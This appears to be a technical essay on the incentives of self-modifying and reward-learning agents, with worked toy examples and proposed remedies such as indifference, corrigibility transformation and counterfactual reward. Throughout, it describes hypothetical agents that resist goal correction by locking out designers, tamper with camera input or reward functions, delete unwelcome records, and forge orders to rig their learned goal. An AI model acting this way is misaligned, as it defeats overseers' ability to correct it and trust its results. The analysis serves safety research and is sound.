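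By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in a modification they make to the agent. It might damage its own circuitry simply because it sees no difference between doing so and not doing so. Designers who assume the agent stands outside the world, where no action can affect it, will usually produce an ignorant agent. But an agent whose world model includes self-modification could also use the ignorant formula.

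Theorem 16 is about realistic agents. Suppose the agent's initial policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic formula, and let π_t be whatever policy the agent has at step t. For every sequence of observations, after the history h that results,

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where Q₁ is the realistic value according to the original utility function. However often the agent has modified itself, its next action is as good by the original goal as the one its original policy would have chosen.

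To prove this, suppose the agent's current policy chooses optimally, and consider a successor that would choose a worse action after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so installing this successor would have a lower expected value than keeping the current policy, and an optimal policy won't install it. Any successor it does install also chooses optimally, so the same argument applies at the next step.

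Everitt and colleagues admit that realistic agents perform well almost by definition, because they measure performance by the same quantity that these agents maximise. Their theorem also shows that no sequence of optimal choices leads the agent to a successor that pursues a different goal. The theorem covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce, so a successor might still act badly in situations that should never arise.

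The designers also don't have to penalise self-modification. This is useful because some modifications are beneficial, such as those that speed up the agent's calculations without changing its behaviour, and it would be hard to write a penalty that exempted only the beneficial ones.

### Hibbard's weaker guarantee

Four years earlier, Hibbard had proved a similar result (Proposition 4). In his setup, a policy returns both an action and the policy to use next, and the optimal policy always returns itself. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard thinks the second assumption is reasonable because any other change would take effort for no gain.

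Much of the guarantee depends on the requirement of a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard proves only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent values keeping its policy and wrecking it equally, so it is safe if it settles ties by changing nothing but not if it settles them at random. A realistic agent does not value the two options equally, so Theorem 16 holds however it settles ties. Theorem 16 is more useful for safety than Hibbard's result because it covers every optimal policy.

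### Corrupted percepts

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent's beliefs are independent of self-modification, meaning that what it expects to observe next depends on its past observations and its past actions in the world, but not on which policy or utility function it has installed. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption and consider it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. The assumption would fail if a customer could inspect the factory program's code and ordered only from programs with a certain goal.

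The agent also has to know what each modification would do to it, and the paper leaves for future work the case where the agent must learn this. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, lists the paper among formal studies whose results depend on their assumptions. It warns that constraints verified for one version of a system may fail after a revision.

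A larger gap concerns percepts, which are whatever the agent receives from its environment, including rewards. The realistic chess agent won't change its utility function, but that function just returns the last reward received. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their result doesn't rule out the agent altering the chessboard program so that it sends high rewards without a win. Doing so would serve the agent's present goal, which is to receive rewards.

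A realist maximiser therefore needs both the right input to its utility function and the right judge of its future. For an agent that can tape photographs over its lens, edit its map and rewrite its goal, the combinations give the following results:

| What the utility function reads | Future goal and map do the scoring | Present goal and model do the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Rewrites its goal or fakes the images | Fakes the images |
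| The warehouse, as modelled | Rewrites its goal or its map | Makes paperclips |

### Scoring with the current reward function

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise rewards, the reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, which a capable agent might be able to alter. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem. He was designing the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its reward function, once it has proved the rewrite beneficial. His solution was for the agent to score every simulated future with its current reward function, even if that function would later change. The paper calls this current-reward-function optimisation.

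Write R(S; θ) for the reward that a state S earns under a reward function with settings θ. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

Σ_t R(S_t; θ_t)

over all later steps t, while an agent that follows Schmidhuber's principle maximises the expected value of

Σ_t R(S_t; θ_k)

An ordinary agent can predict just the rewards it will receive, but the modified agent has to predict states of the world and be able to run its reward function on them. It can't gain by altering θ_k, because θ_k comes before the action.

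Everitt and colleagues use diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. For an ordinary agent, one such chain runs from an action to the later reward function and on to the later reward. Scoring possible futures with the present reward function breaks this chain. But an action may still change the later reward function, which changes the agent's later actions and, through them, the world that the present function scores.

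Whether this matters to the agent depends on how it predicts its own later choices. If the agent considers changes to its goal, it plans backwards from the last step. For each state and each reward function it might have at that point, it works out what it would do, then uses the answers to plan the step before. This is the realistic agent of the 2016 paper. If the agent ignores changes to its goal, it plans as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions, as in the ignorant formula. If the function does change, this agent may undo its own work, for example by clearing away rocks it had spent several steps collecting.

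The analysis relies on three assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
- It carries no information about how the world will change. Otherwise, the agent might alter it in order to learn something from the user's reaction.
- It is state-based, meaning that the reward for a step depends on the world at that step and not on which reward function the agent has by then. Otherwise, the agent could earn reward directly by having a particular goal.

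Under these assumptions, if an agent considers changes to its goal, its only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve that function. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to influence the function. This second result holds without the assumption about information if the agent also assumes that its later selves won't look at their reward functions. Everitt and colleagues concede that the assumptions won't fully hold in many settings.

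### Rocks and diamonds

The same paper compares these agents in a small grid where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers intend the reward to be the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds. If the agent passes the tile where the user stands, the user corrects the function. Two other tiles hold the reward settings for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on either tile flips its setting between −1 and +1.

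The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. If each agent gets everything it is after into the goal area, the scores per step work out as follows:

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward by its own final function | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Considers changes to its goal | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
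| Ignores changes to its goal | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that considers changes has the lowest intended reward because it faithfully pursues a mistaken goal. The agent that ignores them does what the designers intended, but partly because the layout puts the user on its direct route. It has no reason to seek out the user or to avoid a settings tile, so if one had been on its route, it could have changed its own goal by accident.

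Another version of the grid lets the agent alter the input to its reward function. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Visiting a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, where it stays wherever the agent goes. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by filling all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area.

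In Hibbard's remedy, the reward function takes as input the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. The reward then depends on how the agent's model records those beliefs. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model records 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent changed from one model to the other, the same reward function would favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. The agent therefore has to score simulated futures with its present model as well as its present reward function.

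An agent that considers changes to its model may have a reason to keep the model as it is, or to make sure that its reward function changes to match. An agent that ignores these changes has no reason to influence its model, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model is private. Both agents need a reward function that interprets their beliefs correctly. Otherwise, they could score highly by forming beliefs that the function misinterprets.

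### Resistance to correction

If designers give a realistic agent the wrong goal and later try to change it, the agent will resist. Suppose the factory program expects to make 9 paperclips in each of ten steps. Its designers will replace its goal with making staples after the first step, unless it gives up 5 paperclips' worth of work to lock them out.

| Agent | Let the change happen | Prevent it |
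|---|---|---|
| Considers changes to its goal | 9 | 85 |
| Ignores changes to its goal | 90 | 85 |

The agent that considers changes to its goal foresees nine steps of making staples, which are worth nothing under its present goal, so it locks the designers out. The agent that ignores such changes expects 90 paperclips either way, so it won't give up 5 to prevent one. Suppose instead that a disk fault would scramble the goal. The numbers are the same because neither formula distinguishes a fault from a correction, so the first agent repairs the disk and the second lets its goal be destroyed.

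Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protecting the goal from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Designers may make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available actions will follow. SARSA learns instead from the actions the agent actually takes next. Analyses that the paper cites suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the goal, while some variants of SARSA may naturally consider them.

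The same incentive can lead an agent to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues (2016) note that if designers want the utility function to change as the agent learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring, since exploration typically lowers expected utility. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises a related concern about agents that edit what they can represent or how they update. Such edits can preserve short-term performance while making later corrections less effective.

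Language models show signs of a similar preference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) recorded which outcome in each pair a model preferred and measured how the model valued futures in which this preference had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. The paper adds that this does not indicate that current models actively resist such changes.

One proposed remedy, called indifference, compensates the agent for the score it would lose by being corrected. In the staples example, the designers would add 81 points to the agent's score if they changed its goal, 9 for each lost step. Letting the change happen would then be worth 9 + 81 = 90, against 85 for preventing it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a compensating term of this kind to an agent with a stop button, and a second term that keeps the agent from taking into account the score it could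 get after someone presses the button. In a toy simulation, the agent then stopped lobbying to influence when the button was pressed.

The compensated agent's values, 90 and 85, match those of the agent that ignores changes to its goal. A result by Stuart Armstrong explains the match. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he showed that making an agent indifferent to an event is equivalent, in a certain sense, to making it act as if the event could not happen. Indifference therefore shares some of the weaknesses of ignoring goal changes. *Human Control* (2023) reports that indifference removes the incentive to control the designers' instructions but does not make the agent fully correctable. A refinement called causal indifference gives the agent reason to prepare for instructions and to avoid building other agents that would refuse them, but no reason to keep the person in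 charge properly informed.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to remove the resistance without reducing performance. The agent first gets a free way to refuse any update that arrives through an official channel, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates by other means. Its reward is then its own prediction of how well the original goal would do if it took an action and refused updates, plus a small bonus, δ, if it in fact accepts them:

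R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ
R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

The agent maximises only this immediate reward, which it gets on choosing the action and before carrying it out.

Hudson's example is a grid in which the direct route to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A detour leads to a button that disables such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 and the detour 8 when the agent refuses requests, and δ is 0.1. The agent then does best by taking the direct route and accepting requests, which is worth 10.1. Simpler rules fail here. If the designers only forbid refusals, the agent takes the detour and presses the button. If they reward the agent for accepting, it stays near the tile to trigger more requests.

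Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that doesn't include its own persistence, and that until an update arrives, the agent achieves the original goal as well as it would have without the transformation. The proof assumes that an action has the same effects on the world whichever of the two goals the agent has.

The design eases the conflict between accepting corrections and preventing faults by treating changes differently depending on how they arrive. Its prediction Q leaves out only official updates, so a disk fault that would scramble the goal still counts against any action that allows it. The designers have to secure the official channel, since the agent will accept whatever comes through it. They also have to make sure that disabling the channel always lowers the agent's expected utility, because the transformation otherwise gives the agent no strict reason to avoid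 blocking updates.

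## How the model is revised without the goal steering it

A realist maximiser judges every possible future with its present model, so its choices can be only as good as that model. In the paperclip play, neither the paperclips nor the Accurites could take charge of the map without trouble. Designers can instead use a fixed calculation to work out the model from the recorded history. Nobody then chooses what the agent believes, and its goal plays no part in the calculation.

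### Judging a model by the record

Hibbard arrives at this arrangement while discussing his proof that an agent will not replace its own policy. The agent keeps its policy because, by its present probabilities, no other policy would do better. Hibbard argues that the agent has to learn a new predictive model by looking back over its history, because looking forward would mean using the old model to evaluate the new one. This addresses the concern that the agent might also refuse to replace its probabilities with more accurate ones. He keeps the forward-looking test for changes to the utility function and to the rate at which the agent discounts later utility.

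Suppose that in the factory program's model, each run of its fast machine has a 90% chance of making 100 paperclips and a 10% chance of jamming and making none. A slower machine always makes 70 per run. The fast machine then jams in five of its next ten runs, and in a rival model its chance of success is 50%.

If the program judges the rival model by the predicted results of adopting it, the rival looks harmful. The program would switch to the slow machine and, according to its present model, make 70 paperclips a run instead of 90. Any rival that changed the program's choices would fail in the same way, because the program already picks the actions that its present model rates highest.

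Judged on past observations, the rival model scores much higher. The 90% model gives that exact sequence of successes and jams a probability of 0.9^5 × 0.1^5, or about 0.000006. The rival gives it 0.5^10, or about 0.001, which is 165 times as much. Hibbard's formula halves a model's weight for every extra bit of length, so the rival would still score higher if it were seven bits longer.

A third model might describe the jams as the rival does, but with each jam also filling a hidden warehouse with a million paperclips. This model predicts by far the most utility. It still ranks below the rival, because it fits the record no better and takes more bits to write, and the predicted paperclips don't affect the ranking.

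Unlike the Accurites, the calculation also takes no actions and gains nothing from more pens. But it determines only how the agent interprets its record. The agent's actions still affect what goes into the record, as they did when the paperclips destroyed the relay from Sirius.

### Cutting the relay

Suppose there were 100 paperclips at Sirius, and the program assigns a 40% probability to a raid having destroyed them all, so its expected number of remaining paperclips is 60. If there was a raid, the relay will carry an alarm with probability 0.9. If there wasn't, it will carry one with probability 0.2. The probability of an alarm is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the program can calculate in advance what its estimates would be if the alarm came and if it didn't.

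| What the relay carries | Probability | Belief in a raid afterwards | Expected paperclips afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.48 | 0.75 | 25 |
| No alarm | 0.52 | 0.077 | 92.3 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 60 |

The averages match what the program believed before it listened. This is no accident of the numbers. For any hypothesis H and any set of possible observations e,

Σ_e P(e) · P(H | e) = Σ_e P(H and e) = P(H)

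This rule is usually called conservation of expected evidence, and economists know a general form of it as the law of iterated expectations. If an agent expected an observation to raise its belief on average, it would already have reason to hold the higher belief. So if it processes evidence honestly, it can't plan for that evidence to move its belief in a direction it chooses.

The senior paperclip said that listening would have lowered the total. This was true of his map, which showed paperclips until a report removed them. A map that shows 100 paperclips until an alarm arrives, and none afterwards, averages 52 if the paperclips listen and 100 if they don't. But that map was wrong before anyone touched the relay, because it ignored the 40% chance of a raid. A model that includes that risk gives an expected total of 60 paperclips whether or not the relay survives.

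The program also has to remember what it did. If it cut the relay and then forgot, it would take the silence as good news and expect 92 paperclips. That mistake would give a realist no reason to cut the relay, because the model it uses to make that decision still predicts 60.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) gives a hypothetical example much like the relay. A surveillance agent gets rewards for low crime and short-circuits its cameras, so it sees no crime. This works because the reward depends on what the cameras show. If the agent instead estimated how much crime there was, and knew it had disabled the cameras, the dark screens would not lower its estimate.

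Conservation of expected evidence constrains only the average of an agent's possible future beliefs. The agent can still gain by choosing which evidence to collect if its utility is not linear in its belief. Suppose the program scored a point for being at least 90% sure that the Sirius paperclips existed. It now puts the chance at 60%, so it would score nothing if it cut the relay, but it has a 52% chance of scoring the point if it listens. With a different threshold, it could do better by avoiding evidence. An agent that counts expected paperclips has no such reason to prefer one test to another.

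The program also does worse without the relay. Suppose it can send a repair ship that uses up 40 paperclips' worth of wire and restores 80 paperclips if there has been a raid. Without the relay, the ship would restore an average of 32, so it isn't worth sending. After an alarm it would restore an average of 60, for a net gain of 20. An alarm comes 48% of the time, so listening raises the program's expected total from 60 to 69.6. Free information can't lower the expected total, because the program could always ignore it. This assumes that nobody reacts to the program's listening and, as in the theorem about realistic agents, that its observations don't depend on which beliefs it has installed.

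### When accuracy is worth paying for

An agent can therefore value accuracy without having accuracy as a separate goal. Suppose that one of two factories works, each with probability 0.5, and that the working one will make 10 paperclips from the agent's only batch of wire. If the agent guesses which one works, its expected output is 5 paperclips. If it first uses one paperclip's worth of wire to find out, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. It therefore inspects the factories first, even though its utility function counts only paperclips.

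With other numbers the program should guess. Let p be the probability that the likelier factory works, and c the cost of an inspection that always gives the right answer. Guessing is worth 10p and inspecting is worth 10 − c, so inspecting is better only if

c < 10(1 − p)

At even odds, the program should inspect if doing so uses less than 5 units of wire. Once it is 90% sure which factory works, an inspection that uses 1 unit breaks even, and above 90% that inspection is not worthwhile.

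An inspection is worthless to the program if no result would change its choice of factory. Suppose the program is 80% sure that the first factory is the one that works, and the inspector is right only 70% of the time. Even if the inspector picks the second factory, the first is still more likely to work (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, against 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14), so the program would send its wire to the first factory whatever the inspector found.

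Accuracy and utility conflicted in the play because two groups pursued them separately. A single agent avoids this by valuing information according to how many paperclips it helps make, so it won't spend an hour charting leaves if that doesn't help. Hibbard expects that such an agent may also want to increase its ability to observe the world, for the same reason it wants to keep the ability it has.

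The designers still face a milder form of the conflict. They get a model that is accurate where accuracy helps to make paperclips, but perhaps not on other subjects, such as leaves.

### Tampering with what the reward function sees

So far the utility function has taken the agent's model of the factories as its input. If its input is instead something closer to the camera images, the agent still has an incentive to cheat, even if it revises its model honestly. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of cheating "input tampering", and they define it so that ordinary movement doesn't count. When an agent turns its head, the relationship between the world and its camera images changes, but stays within the range the designers intended. Tampering pushes the relationship outside this range, as when a self-driving car exploits a bug in its satellite receiver to appear to have arrived.

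An agent that needs its camera has a reason not to tamper with it. In the 2019 version of the diamond grid, fake diamonds block the agent's view, so it would do well to scout and memorise the route to the goal area before covering its lens. If the reward function has its own camera, this reason disappears, because the agent can fake the reward function's images while keeping its own view clear.

Scoring the future with the present reward function is hard to extend to cameras. Designers would have to give the agent the present relationship between the world and the camera's images, which is complicated and mostly outside their control.

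One remedy is to compute rewards from the whole history. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, then there is a reward function that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. In the 2021 grid, the agent would get a reward only if it stepped up, then right, and then stopped. Everitt and colleagues admit that such a function has little practical use, because designers who knew the policy could program it directly. They would prefer a function that determines from the history whether the agent has completed the task, but such a function is hard to write if the agent can influence the evidence.

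Hibbard proposed computing rewards from belief states, which are the agent's summaries of its history. Rewards could in principle be computed from the history itself, but the summary is more convenient because it already contains everything the agent uses to plan.

This only works if the summary covers the task, and a model that has learned only to predict observations may leave out anything it will never observe, such as the 100 paperclips that nobody in the room could ever see. The problem doesn't arise in the diamond grid, because a fifth fake diamond clears the agent's view. Later observations can then depend on where the real diamonds are, so keeping track of the diamonds helps the model predict them.

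Everitt and colleagues suggest that designers could reward the agent only once its belief state makes clear that the task is complete. The agent would then have a reason to make sure it can see the result. The drawback for a paperclip maximiser is that it would get no reward for paperclips it can never confirm.

### When belief tampering returns

Everitt and colleagues argue that none of the agents in their paper has an incentive to tamper with its own beliefs, even if its rewards depend on them, because each agent chooses its actions using its present beliefs about the future. In the 2019 version, they compare the worry about such tampering to the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined device that would let people believe their lives were perfect.

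They also say the incentive would return if the designers had the agent predict its own future mental states, work out what it would then believe about the world, and attach the reward to those beliefs. Suppose the factory program has learned that its fast machine works half the time, so it now uses the slow one and makes 70 paperclips a run. It can delete the five jams from its record. The calculation that revises the model would then fit only the five remaining successes, and for simplicity, suppose the revised model predicts that the fast machine never jams.

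| What the designers attach the score to | Keep the record | Delete the jams |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips per run, as the program predicts them now | 70 | 50 |
| Paperclips per run that the program will later expect | 70 | 100 |

In the upper row, deleting the jams from the record would lose the program 20 paperclips a run, because it would go back to the worse machine. The lower row shows that an unbiased rule for revising beliefs isn't enough, since a program scored this way could give the rule a falsified record.

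Everitt and colleagues support their argument with a diagram in which the agent can influence its own memory, but the memory affects later reward only through the agent's next action. The agent therefore has a reason to make its memory informative but no reason to make it falsely reassuring. They say that the diagram covers many kinds of belief tampering but not all, and that the question may be subtler for agents that learn which actions lead to reward without building a model. The argument also treats the planner and the model as one agent, so it doesn't cover planners that exploit errors in a separately learned model.

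Besides scoring by the agent's present beliefs, the reward function has to pick out the right part of them. In the diamond grid, the agent's model will probably represent both the pictures on its lens and the real diamonds, perhaps with no clear boundary between the two. How it represents them may also change as the agent learns. The 2019 version suggests training the reward function on continuing feedback from a person, so that it can change with the agent's representation.

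An agent that ignores changes to its model has no reason to tamper with it. But Everitt and Hutter observe that an agent that ignores changes to itself also won't try to improve itself, because it doesn't take into account that better software would help its later choices. The factory program would still inspect the two factories, since it can use the result in its present model, but it would have no reason to replace that model with a better one.

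### Agents for whom optimism pays

These arguments hold only if beliefs have no value of their own. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Brunnermeier and Parker study people, for whom this may be false. Someone who looks forward to a good future is happier now, so the economists count this anticipation as part of present well-being. They then ask which beliefs would give a person the highest average well-being over a lifetime, calculated using the true probabilities. The person takes these beliefs as given and makes the decisions that are best according to them.

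In this model, optimism makes the present more pleasant but leads to worse decisions, because the person can't enjoy expecting to be rich while saving as if they expected to be poor. If beliefs start out accurate, the benefit of a small optimistic bias grows in proportion to the bias. The harm from worse decisions at first grows only with the square of the bias, because a decision close to the best one is almost as good.

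Suppose a bias of b in some probability adds 10b to utility through the pleasure of anticipation and subtracts 50b² through worse decisions. A bias of 0.01 then adds 0.1 and subtracts 0.005. The best bias is 0.1, which adds 1 and subtracts 0.5. At 0.2, the loss equals the gain. Some optimism is better than none whenever the gain from a small bias is proportional to the bias and the loss is proportional to its square.

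One of their examples is a market with a risky asset that has a 75% chance of doing well. In equilibrium, no investor holds the accurate belief: 78% of them put the chance at 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it. Both beliefs give the same well-being because each group looks forward to winning its own bet.

*A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* shows how far a goal can distort an agent's beliefs when nothing limits it. An agent has to cover a distance b through effort, which lowers its utility, and luck, which averages zero. With accurate beliefs, it makes an effort of b/2. If it can choose its beliefs for the pleasure of anticipation, it becomes certain that luck will supply all of b, so it makes no effort and expects a perfect result, but the actual result is worse on average.

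Brunnermeier and Parker also say that accurate beliefs are best when well-being leaves out anticipation and memory and counts only the utility of what actually happens. Optimism then makes decisions worse and brings no benefit. A paperclip maximiser is in this position, because expecting paperclips doesn't add any. The usual argument that rational agents should want accurate beliefs is correct for it, but not for an agent whose utility rises when it expects good outcomes.

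These optimistic investors satisfy conservation of expected evidence, since they update correctly on new evidence and their future beliefs average out to their present ones. Their bias is in the beliefs they started with, so checking for conservation would not reveal it. Designers who want a realist therefore have to keep the goal out of the agent's starting probabilities as well as its updates. Hibbard's rule does this by setting those probabilities according to the length of each program.

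### Errors the present model can't see

A model can still be wrong even if the goal has no influence on how it is revised. Everitt and Hutter do not generally require the true environment to be among the hypotheses their agent considers. If it isn't among them, more evidence can only move the agent from one false hypothesis to another.

Suppose the fast machine jams on every second run, but the factory program considers only models in which each run has the same chance of success. The 50% model fits best and will keep fitting best. It gives every sequence of ten results the same probability, so a perfect alternation of successes and jams is no stronger evidence against it than any other sequence. The program could notice the pattern only if it had another model to compare, and a program that knew about the alternation would use the fast machine on every run that was going to succeed. Brunnermeier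 and Parker note in a footnote that a person who knew their beliefs came from a restricted set of simple models might question them, so it would make sense to allow only errors that the person could not detect.

Even when the true model is on the list, the agent may never collect the evidence for it. Suppose the agent has a machine that makes 60 paperclips a day and an untried one that would make 100. Its model gives the untried machine a 10% chance of making 100 and a 90% chance of making 40, and a one-day trial would show which is right. The agent expects to make 14 fewer paperclips on the day of the trial, in return for a 10% chance of making 40 more on every later day. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if at least four days remain after it.

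If the model gives the chance as one in a thousand, the program needs 499 more days to justify the trial, and if it gives the chance as zero, no number of days is enough. The backward-looking test can't help, because the record contains nothing about a machine the program has never used. The agent decides how much to explore by consulting the model that exploration is supposed to correct, so the more confident it is in a mistake, the less it explores.

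Hibbard deals with this by giving the agent a separate training utility function, which makes it explore until a chosen time, after which the agent switches to its real utility function. Designers can set the time from experience with similar environments, or the agent can set it by checking how accurate its predictions have become. For agents that should keep learning, he suggests alternating between the two functions.

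This brings back the Accurites for part of the time. The agent uses only one function at a time, so the two can't conflict directly, but an agent that foresaw the switch and still judged the future by its training function would have a reason to delay it. The agent would also need a way to know when to resume exploring, and Hibbard suggests that it could again use the accuracy of its predictions. The program that never tries the second machine would always pass this check, because all its predictions about the first machine come true.

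## Utility computed as if the agent had not interfered

Designers who can't write down a goal may have the agent learn it from people's answers, ratings or corrections. This evidence determines what counts as success, and the agent's actions affect which evidence it gets.

Suppose the factory program has to find out whether to make paperclips or staples. At noon its owner will read the order book and install a goal for whichever product has more orders. More of the genuine orders are for staples. In the afternoon, the program could make either 90 paperclips or 40 staples, and each item counts for one point under its own goal and nothing under the other. If the program spends the morning forging orders for paperclips, it will score 90 instead of 40. The program knows that these orders are forged, so it isn't deceiving itself, but the owner still installs the paperclip goal.

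A program that scores every future with its present reward function has no reason to forge orders to get an easier goal, but it either resists the noon update or fails to plan for it. A program can instead score the afternoon by the goal that the owner would have installed if the program had not interfered. The program can then prepare for that goal in the morning, and it gains nothing by changing what the owner reads.

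### Rigging the goal

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. In their main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Banking is easier, so the child gets 10 points if banking becomes the goal and 1 point if medicine does. The child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever goal is right.

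| | Score if banking is the goal | Score if medicine is the goal | Score by the goal the answer installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by one point under either goal. The child asks the mother anyway, because the child is maximising

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

Here π is the child's policy, h is a complete history, and P(R | h) is the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function R after that history. The policy affects this sum by determining both what happens and which reward function scores it.

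Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's choice of policy doesn't affect the reward function it can expect to end up with, averaged over its possible observations. This applies conservation of expected evidence to the goal. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse than another under every candidate goal. If a process is riggable, its reward functions can always be replaced with others that make the agent choose such a policy.

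Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, it can press a switch that reverses the goal but not the side it plays. The learning process is unriggable because the agent has an even chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" whether or not it presses the switch. But the agent presses it, because it will then be trying to lose, which is much easier than winning.

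A stricter condition rules this out. Learning is "uninfluenceable" if the goal depends only on which environment the agent is in, so that the agent can discover the goal but not choose it. In symbols, there must be a fixed rule η that links goals to environments μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

The child's learning is uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the learning is unriggable but not uninfluenceable, because the parents might disagree. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the family determines it.

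A commenter on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, a forum post about this work, guessed that unriggable learning is like a treatment with no effect on average, and that uninfluenceable learning is like one with no effect on any individual. The chess switch reverses the goal in every game but leaves the average unchanged.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected goals. The best behaviour is therefore the same for both, but the counterpart may use strange goals. For the child with independent parents, one version assigns "one and a half times banking minus half of medicine" to the case where both parents would say "banker", and an equal mixture of banking and medicine to the cases where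 they would disagree. Once the mother has said "banker", the possible goals average out to banking.

The chess process is unriggable, so it must have an uninfluenceable counterpart. An agent with that counterpart would also play to lose. Making the learning uninfluenceable stops the agent from steering its goal, but the designers still have to link the goal to the right facts.

### Scoring by what would have been installed

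Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any goal-learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the reward itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing about that reward by doing so.

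A counterfactual reward function is the reward function that would have resulted had the agent followed a fixed harmless policy. In the factory, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The designers choose the harmless policy, such as leaving everything switched off until noon.
2. The program predicts what would have happened under that policy, including which goal the owner would have installed. The owner would have read the genuine orders and chosen staples.
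3. For each plan it could actually follow, the program predicts what the factory would make.
4. It scores those products with the goal from step 2 and picks the best plan.

Forging orders would still make the owner install the paperclip goal, but 90 paperclips would now score 0 and 40 staples would score 40. If the program is unsure what the owner would have done, it assigns each goal the probability that the owner would have installed it under the harmless policy.

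Everitt and colleagues draw this as a twin causal diagram, in which most of the history appears twice. The agent chooses the actions in the actual copy, while in the other copy the harmless policy chooses them and the user updates the reward function in response. Arrows run to each reward from the actual state of the world and from the reward function in the harmless copy. No arrow leads from the agent's real actions into the harmless copy, so the agent can't change the function that scores it. The reward function the user actually installs matters only as a clue to the one they would have installed. Under the same assumptions as for scoring with the present reward function, the agent's only possible reason to influence the actual function is to make it a better clue.

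In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the harmless policy could be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds. It then collects diamonds, even though its initial reward function favours rocks.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid containing a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. Collecting the money earns 10 if the goal is banking, collecting the stethoscope earns 1 if the goal is medicine, and each step subtracts 0.1. The counterfactual agent's goal is whichever one the mother would name, because the harmless policy is to walk to her. The ordinary agent's goal is whichever one the first parent it asks names, or an equal mixture of the two if it asks neither. The last two columns show the rewards for each answer the mother could give.

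| What the agent believes | What the ordinary agent does | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin flip | Asks the father, who is nearer, and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on an unknown answer | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

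In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but her answer counts towards its goal only if it asks her. In the second row, it also knows the answer but avoids asking, because asking would leave it with only the stethoscope to aim for. While it has asked nobody, it values the money at 4.9, which is half of 10, minus 0.1 for one step.

The comparison favours the counterfactual agent by construction, because Armstrong and colleagues both treat the mother's answer as correct and build it into the harmless policy. If the father were the better judge, the same agent would pursue the wrong goal just as reliably. Whoever chooses the harmless policy also chooses whose opinion counts, and under what conditions.

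### Inferring the intended goal directly

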